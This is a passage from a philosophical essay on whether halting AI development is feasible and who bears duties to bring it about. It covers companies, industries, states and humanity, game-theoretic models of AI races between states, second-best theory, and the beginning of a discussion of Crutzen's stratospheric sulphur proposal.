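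An ordinary citizen can make the argument with a fairly clear conscience, since developers' choices are not the citizen's doing. An employee who trains the models can't disclaim those choices as fully. The citizen may decide that supporting the most careful developer is the best remaining option, or may refuse to go along. Cohen thinks poor people can rationally vote against a tax cut that would benefit them, because they don't want to condone how the rich use their power. With AI, refusing might increase the danger to everyone, so resentment alone would be a poor reason to do it.

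### Other people's will and one's own

Lawford-Smith's formula for scalar feasibility has a similar asymmetry. It counts other people's reluctance but not the agent's own, except in cases of very strong pathology. Her reason is that she doesn't want to let agents "off the moral hook". *Making sense of feasibility constraints* also separates other people's unwillingness, which it calls "Rubber Walls", from limits on the agent's own abilities.

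Wiens objects that Lawford-Smith's reason begs the question, because she assumes that a lack of motivation can't cancel a duty and then defines feasibility to fit. The criticism is fair, but Cohen's remark about objective data supplies a better reason. People who are deciding what to do can't treat their own decision as a settled fact, because it is what they are deciding. They can treat someone else's decision that way if they have no influence over it. This doesn't prove that motives never amount to inability, since Claudia's despair isn't a decision, but people who say "we will not stop" are normally reporting one.

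Lawford-Smith accepts an awkward consequence of this asymmetry, which is that being unreliable can get you out of a duty. If I expect you to let me down in a joint project, I will arrange to manage without you, and you will have no part to play. She replies that you may still be to blame for being unreliable, and may have other duties as a result. The same would be true of a company so untrustworthy that its competitors designed a safety agreement without it.

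### A chief executive, a company and a state

Suppose that a chief executive wants to halt training, but her board would replace her within a week with someone who would restart it. The directors' attitude is a soft constraint on her, and a year-long halt is barely feasible for her alone. She can still refuse to approve the next training run, argue with the board, or resign and say why. She might lose her job by doing these things, but she is able to do them. The directors can't use her excuse, because the unwillingness is theirs. If they say that the shareholders would replace them, they are in her position, and the same question arises about the shareholders.

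A company may say that it can't stop because its investors and customers would leave and it would go bankrupt. Their choices are soft constraints on its survival. The company can feasibly stop, even if it may be infeasible to stop *and* stay in business. Its objection is then about what it would lose by stopping. Such objections can be serious, and Janna's case would be harder if she had faced ruin. Staff would lose their livelihoods, and creditors might sell the company's chips and models to someone more reckless. But investors' losses weigh little against a risk of catastrophe for people who never agreed to bear it. The company should also check that a halt would ruin it, since it could go on selling the models it already has.

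If a state's government could enact a five-year halt, but its voters would elect a party that ended it after one year, the voters' attitude is a soft constraint on the government. The voters themselves can't cite that attitude to show that a five-year halt is impossible, because it is their own unwillingness.

It is less clear what the government should do. *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund's (2020) summary of his book, discusses Professor Procrastinate, who has a duty to accept a book review and write it, but who will never write it if he accepts. Given that he won't write it, perhaps he ought not to accept, since accepting would only make things worse. Similarly, the country may have a duty to adopt the halt and keep it, while the government would do better not to adopt one that will collapse. That depends on whether a one-year halt is worse than none. It might be, if careful developers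 lost their lead and nobody used the year for safety research.

Procrastinate's case also shows where the asymmetry must be applied carefully. He is responsible for his future laziness, but he would be foolish to ignore it when he answers the journal. Lawford-Smith seems to allow for this in another paper where, according to Wiens, she accepts that an action can be unavailable to people whose record strongly suggests that they won't do it. A company that expects to abandon a voluntary halt as soon as a rival pulls ahead should also take that into account. Because the failure would be its own fault, it should make the halt harder to abandon, for instance by asking for a law that binds it.

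### "Someone else would build it"

The developer's best reply to Cohen is that holding back would change only who builds the technology. Lawford-Smith's asymmetry permits this reply because it appeals to other people's motivation.

Cohen considers a weaker version of the reply. A member of a large band of kidnappers could truthfully say that the child would remain captive even if he left. Cohen thinks this doesn't justify his conduct, though he may be less responsible than a kidnapper who acts alone. If a developer means only that its contribution makes no difference, it is in much the same position. (Whether a whole industry can be at fault when no member could change the outcome alone is a further problem.)

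A careful developer usually makes a stronger claim, that leaving would make matters worse. This is more like joining a group of kidnappers to make sure that the child is fed, and to help her escape if possible. Her parents may accept this reason from someone who really does look after her, if the others would have taken her anyway. But it wouldn't justify taking a share of the ransom or helping to plan the next kidnapping. Likewise, the claim justifies only as much building as the developer must do to make AI safer.

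The reply also depends on rivals behaving the same way whatever the developer does. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 12% if only the rivals build advanced AI, and 10% if the careful developer builds it too and the rivals don't change their behavior. If the extra competition leads the rivals to skip safety tests, and this adds three points, the risk becomes 13%, and everybody would be safer if the developer had stayed out. The developer would then be partly responsible for the rivals' refusal to stop.

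If the facts support it, a single developer can justify building risky AI by saying that its rivals will build it anyway, but this doesn't justify the conduct of the industry as a whole. Cohen calls a justification "comprehensive" only if the behaviour it takes for granted is also justified. "We should build because they will" takes the rivals' behaviour for granted, so that behaviour needs to be justified too. If every developer gives this reason, each is relying on the others' refusal to stop, which the others could reverse.

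We can judge whether a developer means what it says partly by what it does to change its rivals' minds. Cohen observes that the more sincerely people accept the first premise of such an argument, the less willing they should be to make the second one true. A company that wants everyone to be safe from AI, and regrets that its rivals won't stop, should welcome a law that would stop them all. If it lobbies against that law, it resembles the people in one of Cohen's examples who complain about the city's street cleaning while dropping their hamburger boxes in the gutter.

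## What companies, states and unorganised groups can be required to do

People who say "we can't halt AI" rarely explain who "we" are. An AI company can stop its own training runs but not its rivals'. All the companies together could stop every training run, but nobody makes decisions for the whole industry. If "ought" implies "can", and nobody in particular can bring about a general halt, then perhaps nobody has a duty to do so, and every developer could carry on without anyone doing wrong. Philosophers who write about groups disagree over how much of this reasoning to accept.

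### Which groups can decide

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has aims and views about the world, and acts on those views to pursue its aims. Such a group needs a way to turn its members' opinions into a position it can act on, and a majority vote on every question may not provide one. Suppose a company's three directors agree that they should pause training if a new model is dangerous and a pause would help. The first director believes both. The second thinks the model is dangerous but a pause would be useless. The third thinks a pause would help if the model were dangerous, but that it is safe. Two of the three think the model is dangerous, two think a pause would help, and two vote against pausing. To avoid contradicting itself, the board might vote only on the first two questions and accept what follows. It would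 then pause, although most of the directors oppose pausing. For List and Pettit, a decision of this kind belongs to the group because it can't be inferred from what most members want.

Companies and states usually qualify as group agents. *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories* (Lawford-Smith, 2010) discusses two accounts of group agency. The philosopher Peter French compared a company's organisation chart to a grammar that combines staff decisions into a company decision. The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that states have intentions even though they almost certainly aren't conscious. One of his examples is a military unit that can fight although no soldier knows what all the others are doing. Intentions of this kind are enough for Lawford-Smith's purposes, because to predict what a group will do, people need only know its aims and see that it pursues them fairly consistently.

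An industry has no such procedure, and humanity is even further from being an agent. An industry may have a trade association, which could be a group agent when it lobbies or publishes standards, but the association can't halt training unless its members have given it authority over their computers.

### A crowd in the vineyard

In the vineyard example, a fruit-pickers' union could bring in the grapes before they rotted. Lawford-Smith also considers a set of people with no union. The harvest is feasible if they are willing, because they might agree to pick the grapes together, but not if one is willing and all the others refuse. She attributes the difference to whether the people have a group-level procedure for coordinating what they do. Her thesis two years earlier was more permissive and allowed a mere "set of agents" to make an outcome feasible.

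Her explanation conflates organisation with willingness. Willing strangers could clear the vineyard without any procedure if each started on an empty row, and a union can be unwilling too. Organisation matters because it changes whose unwillingness is the obstacle. If the union votes to stay at home, the harvest is still feasible for it, because Lawford-Smith doesn't count an agent's own reluctance. When a hundred unorganised pickers stay at home, the harvest is barely feasible for any of them, because the other ninety-nine won't come. The harvest is lost in both cases, but only the union has failed to do something that was feasible for it.

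AI developers benefit in the same way from being unorganised. If ten companies merged, the new company couldn't excuse itself by saying its divisions refuse to stop. It would be strange if the ten could escape a duty just by staying separate.

### How a group's duty falls on its members

Even a group agent can act only through its members. Lawford-Smith imagines a furniture removal company whose four members drop a piano and trap a child under it. The company ought to lift the piano, which takes all four men. But if one man has good reason to think the others are about to run away, he should go and find help, because he can't lift it alone. Lawford-Smith concludes that each man ought to take a share of the weight suited to his strength, unless he reasonably believes that at least one of the others won't. If all four reasonably expect the others to let them down, and nobody lifts, the company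 is to blame, though perhaps none of its members is.

The right condition depends on the task, and she distinguishes four kinds:

- When everyone's help is necessary, as with the piano, a member is excused by a reasonable belief that someone else won't help.
- When a certain number of helpers is enough, a member is excused by a reasonable belief that enough others will help.
- When extra helpers would get in the way, a member should hold back if enough others are already helping.
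- When every contribution does some good, other people's inaction is no excuse.

If even one company continues building risky AI, a halt by the others might not achieve its purpose. Paying for research on inspections, by contrast, helps a little whatever others do. A company that reasonably expects its rivals to continue may therefore have an excuse for not halting, but that expectation doesn't excuse refusing to help make a halt easier.

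The belief also has to be reasonable. If the other three men are already crouching by the piano, Kewa can't excuse himself by stubbornly doubting that they will lift. The case is harder if the members conspire not to help, so that each has excellent evidence that the others won't. Lawford-Smith accepts that this frees them from the duty to lift, but says they are to blame for conspiring. Executives who keep announcing that their companies will never stop can give one another similar evidence without meeting. Their rivals may be entitled to believe these announcements, but the executives are still responsible for making them.

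A group's duties pass down to its members, but what it can do depends on what they can do. Lawford-Smith thinks the German army probably couldn't have overthrown Hitler, despite its weapons, training and access to him, because any soldier who began to plan a coup would soon have confided in an informant and been killed. As she recognises, this stretches "couldn't" to cover what was merely very dangerous. Some officers did attempt a coup in July 1944. Whatever we conclude about the army, an AI company is in a much easier position, because its engineers don't risk their lives by switching off a training run when the directors tell them to.

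### Duties to organise, and duties without organisation

If only agents can have duties, a crowd has none, but its members may have a duty to turn it into a group that can act. The philosopher Stephanie Collins calls these collectivisation duties. Suppose several strangers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble and can reach him only by forming a human chain. On Collins's view, the strangers as a group have no duty to rescue him, because they are not yet a group agent, but each of them has a duty to take steps towards organising a rescue, such as calling to the others and taking someone's hand.

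Lawford-Smith points out that whether someone can form a group depends on at least one other person being willing. Once the group exists, it has options that none of its members had alone, including recruiting more members. So an AI company that wants a halt could start by agreeing on limits and inspections with one rival and then invite others to join, rather than trying to persuade the whole industry at once. If nobody will join, its duty to organise shrinks to something like staying ready and continuing to ask.

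Disputes about what humanity can do are often about which agents to count. One person says that a goal is infeasible because no existing body could achieve it, while another says that it is feasible because existing bodies could create one that could. Lawford-Smith thinks either may be right, depending on the purpose. She also allows people to leave out an agent they are sure won't cooperate. Someone who doubts that China would keep a promise to cut emissions can ask what the other states could achieve without it. But if an American official leaves China out when asking whether a general halt to AI is feasible, the halt is infeasible by assumption, and the official has learned nothing about whether China would agree to one.

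Other philosophers hold that unorganised groups can have duties of their own. Virginia Held defended this view as early as 1970. In one of her cases, passengers in an underground train watch one man strangle another. Several of them could easily overpower the attacker together, and it is obvious that they should. Held considers them responsible as a group for standing by, although they are strangers with no way of taking decisions. She adds that when it isn't obvious what to do, such a group may be responsible for failing to organise itself to decide.

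Bill Wringe argues that even a group as large as humanity can have duties. Humanity can't respond to them itself, but individual people can by doing their parts. Felix Pinkert and Anne Schwenkenbecher tie such duties more closely to what the members can do jointly. In 2013, Schwenkenbecher denied that all human beings together have a duty to stop climate change, because they cannot act jointly. A handful of AI companies whose leaders know each other are much more like the passengers on the train than humanity is.

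Both camps would advise a company to approach its rivals, but they describe the failure differently when no company does. If only individuals and organised groups have duties, each company has separately failed to organise. If the companies also have a duty together, they have failed in that too. The difference matters most when no individual company appears to have failed.

### Two doctors who stay away

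Estlund devised a case of this kind. A patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, cuts him open and another, Patch, stitches him up. Cutting without stitching would only make his death worse. Neither doctor comes, and neither would have come even if the other had. Slice ought not to cut, because Patch won't be there to stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch, because Slice won't cut. The patient dies even though each doctor seems to be doing the right thing given what the other will do.

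Even if each doctor has a duty to operate *if* the other does, neither breaches it, because the condition is never met, as Estlund points out in a passage that Stemplowska (2016) quotes in *Feasibility*. Each doctor is also at fault for being unwilling to operate and for not telephoning the other, but if Patch would have refused anyway, Slice's call would not have saved anyone. Two AI companies that would both continue whatever the other did are in much the same position, since each can say that halting alone would achieve nothing.

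Estlund (2019), in *The Puzzle of Plural Obligation*, argues that a moral requirement can apply to several agents who do not form a group agent, whether or not it obligates any of them individually. In his example, two doctors together violate a requirement to cut and stitch, although neither violates a requirement to do their part. He needs this idea for his account of social justice, since a society may not be an agent either. In his reply to critics, Estlund says that a plural requirement is not a duty of the usual sort, because it applies to the set of agents and not to its members.

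A plural requirement doesn't necessarily imply a separate requirement to do each part of it. Estlund gives the example of a society that ought to build certain institutions and comply with them. If it won't comply, it doesn't follow that it ought to build them, and arguably it ought not to. Similarly, two states might be under a plural requirement to halt AI development, although neither ought to halt if the other will continue.

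A plural requirement gives little guidance about what to do next, and critics may reasonably wonder what it means for something to be morally required if nobody in particular is obliged to do it. Still, on this view, AI developers may together have done wrong even if each has made the best choice available given what the others will do.

### Stemplowska on knowing how to act together

The principle that ought implies can raises the separate question of whether the doctors could have operated. On the conditional account of feasibility, they could have, because they would have succeeded if both had tried. Stemplowska thinks this account makes joint action look too easy. She imagines a proposal that three billion people each touch their nose next Tuesday. They would almost certainly succeed if they all tried, but that hardly shows that three billion scattered people can do it together.

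Her alternative applies the incentive test she uses for individuals, but also requires that the people know how to perform the action together. Imagining a huge prize for everybody who touches their nose on Tuesday doesn't show that a group can do it if nobody has told them the day. The test also depends on how likely they are to act together, rather than how likely each is to act. If ten AI companies each had a 95% chance of halting in response to some incentive, independently of one another, the chance of all ten halting would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

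Stemplowska argues that some joint actions that look feasible are not. According to Estlund, she denies that Slice knows how to do her part of the operation, because with Patch absent nothing Slice does would count as doing her part. He replies that if I know my duet partner won't turn up, I still know how to play the music and which part is mine. He also imagines two musicians who each play in the slim hope that the other will join in, when in fact only a curtain separates them. It would be odd to say that they played the duet unintentionally.

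Estlund seems right about the doctors, who know exactly what to do, but developers who want to halt may not. They would need to settle which training runs count as too large, whether a company may keep improving its existing models, and who may inspect whose data centres. Until someone answers these questions, ten willing companies could all try to halt and do incompatible things. A draft agreement could solve that problem even before anyone signed it, so this kind of ignorance would not make a halt infeasible for long.

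### Two games between states

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can distinguish what states can do from what they have reason to do. Suppose states A and B must each choose whether to halt AI development or continue, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoffs in two games, with higher numbers for outcomes A prefers. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

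| A's choice | B's choice | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Halt | 4 | 4 |
| Halt | Continue | 0 | 0 |
| Continue | Halt | 3 | 5 |
| Continue | Continue | 2 | 2 |

In both games, each state can halt, but neither can produce a mutual halt by itself. The payoffs describe what a state would gain or lose, not what it is able to do. A government that says it "can't" halt because it would end up with 0 is giving a reason not to halt alone.

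An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. In the assurance game, a mutual halt is stable, because a state that broke it would get 3 instead of 4. Mutual continuing is stable too, since a state that halted alone would get 0 instead of 2. Both prefer the mutual halt, but each has to trust the other. If p is the probability that B halts, A does better by halting when

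4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means when p is above two thirds. Inspections can provide some of this trust. They may also make it less dangerous to be wrong, because a state that quickly discovers that its rival has continued can resume. If that raises the payoff for halting alone from 0 to 1, each state needs to be only slightly more than 50% confident in the other.

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust is not enough to secure a mutual halt. A gets 5 instead of 4 by continuing if B halts, and 2 instead of 0 if B continues, so continuing is better for A whatever it expects B to do. Both states would prefer a mutual halt, but they need enforcement to reach it because only mutual continuing is stable. A penalty of 2 for a state that continues alone would cut its payoff from 5 to 3, less than the 4 it gets from a mutual halt, which turns the game into the assurance game. If inspectors caught only half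 of violations, the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same average effect. Even with the penalty, the states would need to trust each other, because mutual halting and mutual continuing are both stable in the assurance game.

If the states choose again every year, each can punish the other without help from outside. Suppose that both halt, and that if either cheats, the other continues for ever after. The cheat gets 5 in the first year and 2 a year from then on, instead of 4 every year. If d is the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, cheating doesn't pay when

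4/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + 2d/(1 − d)

or when d is at least one third. If a violation stays hidden for two years, d must be at least 0.58, so slow detection makes the halt harder to sustain. But the threat of later punishment is worthless if a year or two of cheating is enough to build superintelligence and win outright.

Researchers disagree about which game better describes the AI race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that some writers argue it is a trust dilemma, because racing increases the danger of war and loss of control for everyone. Others model it as a prisoner's dilemma.

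### Would a moratorium serve a state's own interests?

Roussel and colleagues try to work out when each description is correct, in response to critics who say that a moratorium on superintelligence is infeasible because every state has a selfish reason to defect. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The critics' premise is strictly about what states will want rather than what they can do, but it is important if it is true.

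In the model, two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. A state that wins the race safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states suffer a cost C. A winner that paused avoids this for certain, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. So if s is the winner's chance of staying safe, it is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The expected payoff of state i against state j is

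P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

Racing increases a state's chance of winning. How much depends on σ, which represents uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, even a slight lead is nearly decisive. Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, let s be 0.85, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. The state does better by pausing, if its rival pauses, when

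C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

It does better by pausing even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

For two equally capable states, L is 0.5. The table gives the resulting thresholds for the three combinations of W and σ that Roussel and colleagues use in their examples.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
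|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times (Trust), it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, as in the assurance game. Above 8.9 times (Safe Harmony), each state does better by pausing, whatever the other does. A smaller prize for the winner, or more uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, lowers both thresholds.

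A fourth situation, Subversion, can arise when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If C is 2, the leader does better by pausing whether or not its rival does. The laggard races, because it would join the pause only if C were at least 3.6, and the leader's pause gives the laggard a chance to catch up. Getting the laggard to pause requires either a penalty for racing or a share in the benefits of winning, and reassuring the leader doesn't help.

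These thresholds seem low for something that might kill everyone. Most people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning a technological race is good. But feasibility depends on how governments compare the two, and Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium currently seems limited. They argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI safety of the same year. This is rather weak evidence of a lasting trend, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and a poll of Americans is little help in judging how the Chinese government weighs the danger.

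The word "pause" is also misleading. In the model, a state that pauses takes every precaution but can still win the race, so the result supports extreme caution more directly than a halt. Suppose that under a halt neither state builds superintelligence at all, and that each values this outcome at h. A state that broke the halt would be certain to win, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, so the halt is stable only if

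h ≥ 0.85 − 0.15C

If W is 1 and h is 0.5, the value equal rivals can expect in the model when both pause, C has to be at least 2.3 instead of 1.6. If h is 0, meaning that a world without superintelligence is no better for a state than losing everything to its rival, C has to be at least 5.7. A halt is therefore harder to sustain than what the model calls a pause, but it may still be possible for a government that takes extinction seriously.

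Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications: there are only two states, they choose only once, they agree about C, and the race ends when one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues expect that additional states would make a moratorium harder, and that uncertainty about who is ahead would make it easier. Disagreement about C could matter more than either. If one government puts C at 10 and its equal rival puts it at 1, the first government will pause in all three examples, but its rival will race in the first example.

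The model undermines the claim that self-interest must always drive states to race, since the claim is false under a wide range of assumptions. It can't show that those assumptions hold for real states. If real states are in the Trust region, a government that races because it expects its rival to race is acting rationally, but it helps cause an outcome that both would prefer to avoid.

### From one company to humanity

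The groups that people have in mind when they say "we" differ both in whether they are agents and in what they can do.

| Group | Is it an agent? | What it can do alone | Where the duties lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Yes | Stop its own training, and offer to bind itself if rivals do | With the company |
| The AI industry | No | Nothing as an industry | With each company, and perhaps with all of them jointly |
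| A state | Yes, if imperfectly | Halt development on its territory, fund inspections, propose a treaty | With the state |
| A pair of states | Only if they create a joint body that can decide for both | Nothing as a pair until then, though each state can halt its own developers | With each state, and perhaps with both jointly |
| Humanity | No | Nothing as a whole | With states, companies and individuals, and on Wringe's view with humanity too |

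States are less unified than they appear in the games. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American president's party is also playing a game against the other party, with an election every four years, and may make choices that harm the country in the long run. This makes a state's behaviour harder to predict, but the state can still pass laws and keep treaties, and its government is accountable for what it does in the state's name.

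A legislature can halt the developers on its territory without waiting for them to organise, so it matters less than developers sometimes imply that the industry is not a single agent. Their disunity is a reason to legislate, because each company would know that the same rule binds the others.

Two states have no shared legislature, so they have to set up any binding arrangement themselves. They could begin with a commission that only inspects data centres, and later give it the power to decide what counts as a violation and to impose penalties agreed in advance. At some point the commission might become a group agent with duties of its own. Before then, the claim that "the two countries can't agree" is about two separate governments, each of which could make an offer, answer one, or let inspectors in first. If one has made serious offers and the other has ignored them, the first has done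 much of what anyone could require of it, and the second can't claim that a halt is beyond its power.

People with no authority over any of these bodies have smaller duties. An engineer can't halt her AI company, let alone the industry. But she may be able to find one colleague who shares her worries, and the two of them can start a staff association that asks the directors what they have offered their rivals.

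## Ideal and nonideal theory, with climate engineering as a test

Many people who reject a halt to AI concede that everyone would be safer if all developers held back, but they object that this would happen only in an ideal world and that we have to decide what to do in this one. Political philosophers have argued for decades about how much we can learn about our world from theories made for an ideal one, but they use "ideal" in several senses. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, sorts these into three, based on whether people comply with what a theory requires, which facts the theory takes into account, and whether it describes a final goal or the steps toward it.

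### When others do not comply

The sense about compliance comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls mostly asked what justice requires of a society that is developed enough to be just and whose members all do what justice demands of them. He called this ideal theory, and thought people needed it to understand systematically how to respond to injustice. Critics reply that we can use it to identify who is failing to comply, but not to work out what everybody else should do about it.

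Valentini gives three examples of how other people's failures can affect someone's duties. Sandra lives in an unjust society and gives away her fair share of the money needed to end its poverty. Nobody else does, and many people would say that Sandra should give much more because she is rich enough to do so easily. Hugh spends his fair share of time, five hours a week, campaigning for reform. The campaign needs more campaigners rather than longer hours from Hugh, so he may have no duty to do more. Jason could save an activist from unjust imprisonment if enough people joined him in protest, but none will. Protesting alone would achieve nothing and make him enemies, so perhaps he needn't do even his share. Valentini doubts that a single rule covers all three cases, and suggests that people ought to do what is reasonably within their power.

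A careful AI developer may resemble all three people at once. Its safety research does some good whatever its rivals do, so their neglect is a reason to do more of it, as with Sandra. Its lobbying for a law may be like Hugh's campaigning. Halting alone would resemble Jason's protest, but only if it would achieve nothing. Rivals' noncompliance can therefore excuse a developer from one duty while making another more demanding.

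### Which facts to take into account

Theories are also called ideal when they leave out awkward facts. G. A. Cohen, who devised the kidnapper argument, went furthest by arguing that basic moral principles don't depend on facts at all. Suppose someone says companies should test their models before release because untested models can be dangerous. The danger is a fact, and it supports the rule only because of a further principle, perhaps that nobody should expose others to serious danger for profit. That principle would still hold if every model were harmless, although it would then give no reason for testing. Cohen thought that anyone who kept asking why a fact matters would eventually reach a principle that rests on no facts.

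Cohen held that justice is one value among several and doesn't by itself tell us what to do. People have to combine it with other values and with facts about what is feasible to arrive at what he called rules of regulation. Rawls thought instead that principles of justice respond to the human condition, including moderate scarcity and limited altruism. Some philosophers consider this a dispute about the word "justice". Valentini suspects that it is more than that, because people treat demands of justice as especially weighty and as giving rise to rights.

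Cohen's view gives an advocate of a halt only limited support. If he is right, a rival's recklessness can't change the basic principles, but it can still change what a careful developer ought to do.

Political realists, such as Bernard Williams and Raymond Geuss, complain that even Rawls left out too much. They want political philosophers to pay more attention to power, and many of them put peace and order before justice. Valentini thinks that theorists can mislead both by including unpleasant facts and by leaving them out. Suppose justice requires the rich to give 60% of their income to the poor. A theorist who allows for the selfishness of the rich might recommend 1%, which they might give, but this would obscure how badly they are behaving. Valentini agrees with the political theorist Joseph Carens that the right degree of realism depends on the question. A legislature that expects AI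 companies to resist long safety tests might sensibly settle for a two-week test, but the companies shouldn't conclude that two weeks is all they owe the public.

Southwood warns against confusing unrealistic assumptions with infeasible demands. Suppose one theorist assumes that all AI companies are honest, and concludes that each should publish its safety tests. The assumption is false, but any company could publish its tests. Another theorist assumes, realistically, that most companies will race, and concludes that the most careful one must build a provably safe superintelligence before the others finish. That may well be impossible. Someone who dismisses a halt because its advocates "imagine a better world" is criticising their assumptions, and still has to show that a halt is infeasible.

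### The next step and the destination

In his later work Rawls also used "ideal theory" to mean an account of a long-term goal, and "nonideal theory" to mean an account of how to reach it, usually in gradual steps. He required each step to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. The philosopher A. John Simmons defends this view in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). On his reading, an effective step must lead towards the ideal, so a step that improves matters today may still be the wrong one.

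The economist Amartya Sen doubts that people need to know the ideal to compare the alternatives. They can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing the height of Everest, and they can see that racial discrimination makes a society less just without describing a perfectly just one. Sen adds that knowing the ideal isn't enough, because people also need a way to measure how far each alternative falls short of it. Simmons replies that the taller of two lesser peaks is the better choice only if both are on equally feasible paths to the highest one.

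In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus worried about cases where people must choose between improving their society now and pursuing a distant ideal. People can judge the effects of small changes to their own society fairly well, but they know much less about how a very different society would work. If they pass up an improvement to pursue the ideal, they give up a fairly certain benefit for one they may have misjudged.

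Gaus's warning applies to both sides of the argument about AI. An advocate of a permanent halt may be wrong about what the world would be like after decades of enforcement. People who would build superintelligence to end disease and poverty are also accepting a danger now for the sake of a world nobody has seen. Sen's point is more helpful to supporters of a halt, since they don't need to know the perfect AI policy to argue that a 2% risk of catastrophe is better than a 10% risk.

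Simmons's conditions are demanding for a developer that says it is building powerful AI now to gain the influence to bring about a halt later. Imposing the risk must be permissible, gaining the influence must be possible, and the influence must be likely to lead to a halt. If the developer's methods help its rivals catch up, the plan may fail the last condition. A modest treaty could also fail it if governments agreed to limit this year's models but promised in return never to inspect existing data centres. The limits would be an improvement, but the promise might make a verified halt impossible.

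Judging which steps are likely to succeed requires some idea of who has power and how they lose it. Burke Hendrix compares accounts of the obstacles to social change that derive from Mill, Marx and Foucault, and argues that nonideal theorists should generally say how their work relates to a theory of power. Someone who thinks governments mostly do what AI companies want will expect less from a campaign for legislation than someone who thinks voters can force governments to act.

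### The second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, it is generally no longer best to meet all the others, even when that is still possible. In an ideal market, for example, no firm has a monopoly and polluters pay for the damage they do. If nobody can make polluters pay, breaking up a monopoly that sells a dirty fuel may do harm, because competition will lower the price and people will burn more of it.

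With AI, the risk of catastrophe can rise even when more developers do what they would do in the ideal case. In an invented example, the risk might be 2% if all developers hold back and 10% if none does. If only the most careful developer holds back, the risk might rise to 12%, because the race continues without the company that did most of the safety research.

This supports the careful developer's claim that it shouldn't simply act as it would in an ideal world, but it doesn't show that the developer should build as fast as it can. By the same calculation as for a treaty, holding back lowers the risk if there is more than a 20% chance that everyone else will follow. The developer can also offer to hold back once the others do. If they refuse, the risk stays at 10%, and if they accept and keep their word, it falls to 2%. On these figures, making the offer is never worse than saying nothing,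 so a developer that appeals to the second best should make it.

The theorem also applies only to someone who faces the constraint. The careful developer can't make its rivals hold back, so it has to choose between 10% and 12% unless they change their minds. A government with authority over all the developers can choose 2%.

Wiens argues in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the theorem matters for principles as well as for policies and institutions. Philosophers have widely applied it only to policies and institutions. For example, fairness might require that people consent to serious risks and share the benefits equally. If getting everyone's consent is impossible, equal sharing may no longer be the right principle, since perhaps the people most at risk should get more. In *Assessing Ideal Theories* (2016), Wiens accepts that ideals can still be appropriate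 targets for reform, but the theorem changes how philosophers should choose them. They need evidence about what causes what, and they have to compare the alternatives that remain.

### Crutzen's "pious wish"

A debate about cooling the planet provides a good test of these ideas, because it has gone on for twenty years and starts from an argument much like the necessity claim. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on atmospheric chemistry, set it off with *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006). ("Albedo" is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects.)

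Burning fossil fuels releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and sulphur, which forms particles that cool it by reflecting sunlight. Crutzen cited an estimate that particle pollution causes more than 500,000 premature deaths a year. Cleaning the air would save lives but also speed up global warming.

Crutzen suggested deliberately putting sulphur in the stratosphere, using balloons or artillery. Particles stay there for one or two years, compared with about a week in the lower atmosphere, so a few percent as much sulphur would produce similar cooling. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had already shown that this works. It put about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere, and the Earth's surface cooled by an average of 0.5°C the following year. Crutzen calculated that one or two million tonnes a year, at a cost of $25–50 billion, would replace the cooling lost by cleaning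 the air. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take nearly three times as much. The sulphur might damage the ozone layer, and it would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic.

He called cutting emissions "by far the preferred way" to resolve the dilemma. But stabilising carbon dioxide levels would require cuts of 60–80%, and emissions had risen by 2% between 2001 and 2002. He wrote that the best outcome would be for emissions to fall so far that nobody needed the sulphur, though he added, "Currently, this looks like a pious wish."

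Crutzen's pessimism was a prediction about what governments would do, which is a sensible basis for contingency planning. He didn't say that they were unable to cut emissions, and he didn't excuse them for failing to. He wrote that the possibility of cooling the planet "should not be used to justify inadequate climate policies". He asked only for research, starting with computer models and moving to small tests in the atmosphere if the results were encouraging.

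### Arming the future

*Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (Gardiner, 2010) sets out the reasoning in nine steps, shortened here. Geoengineering, or climate engineering, means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale.

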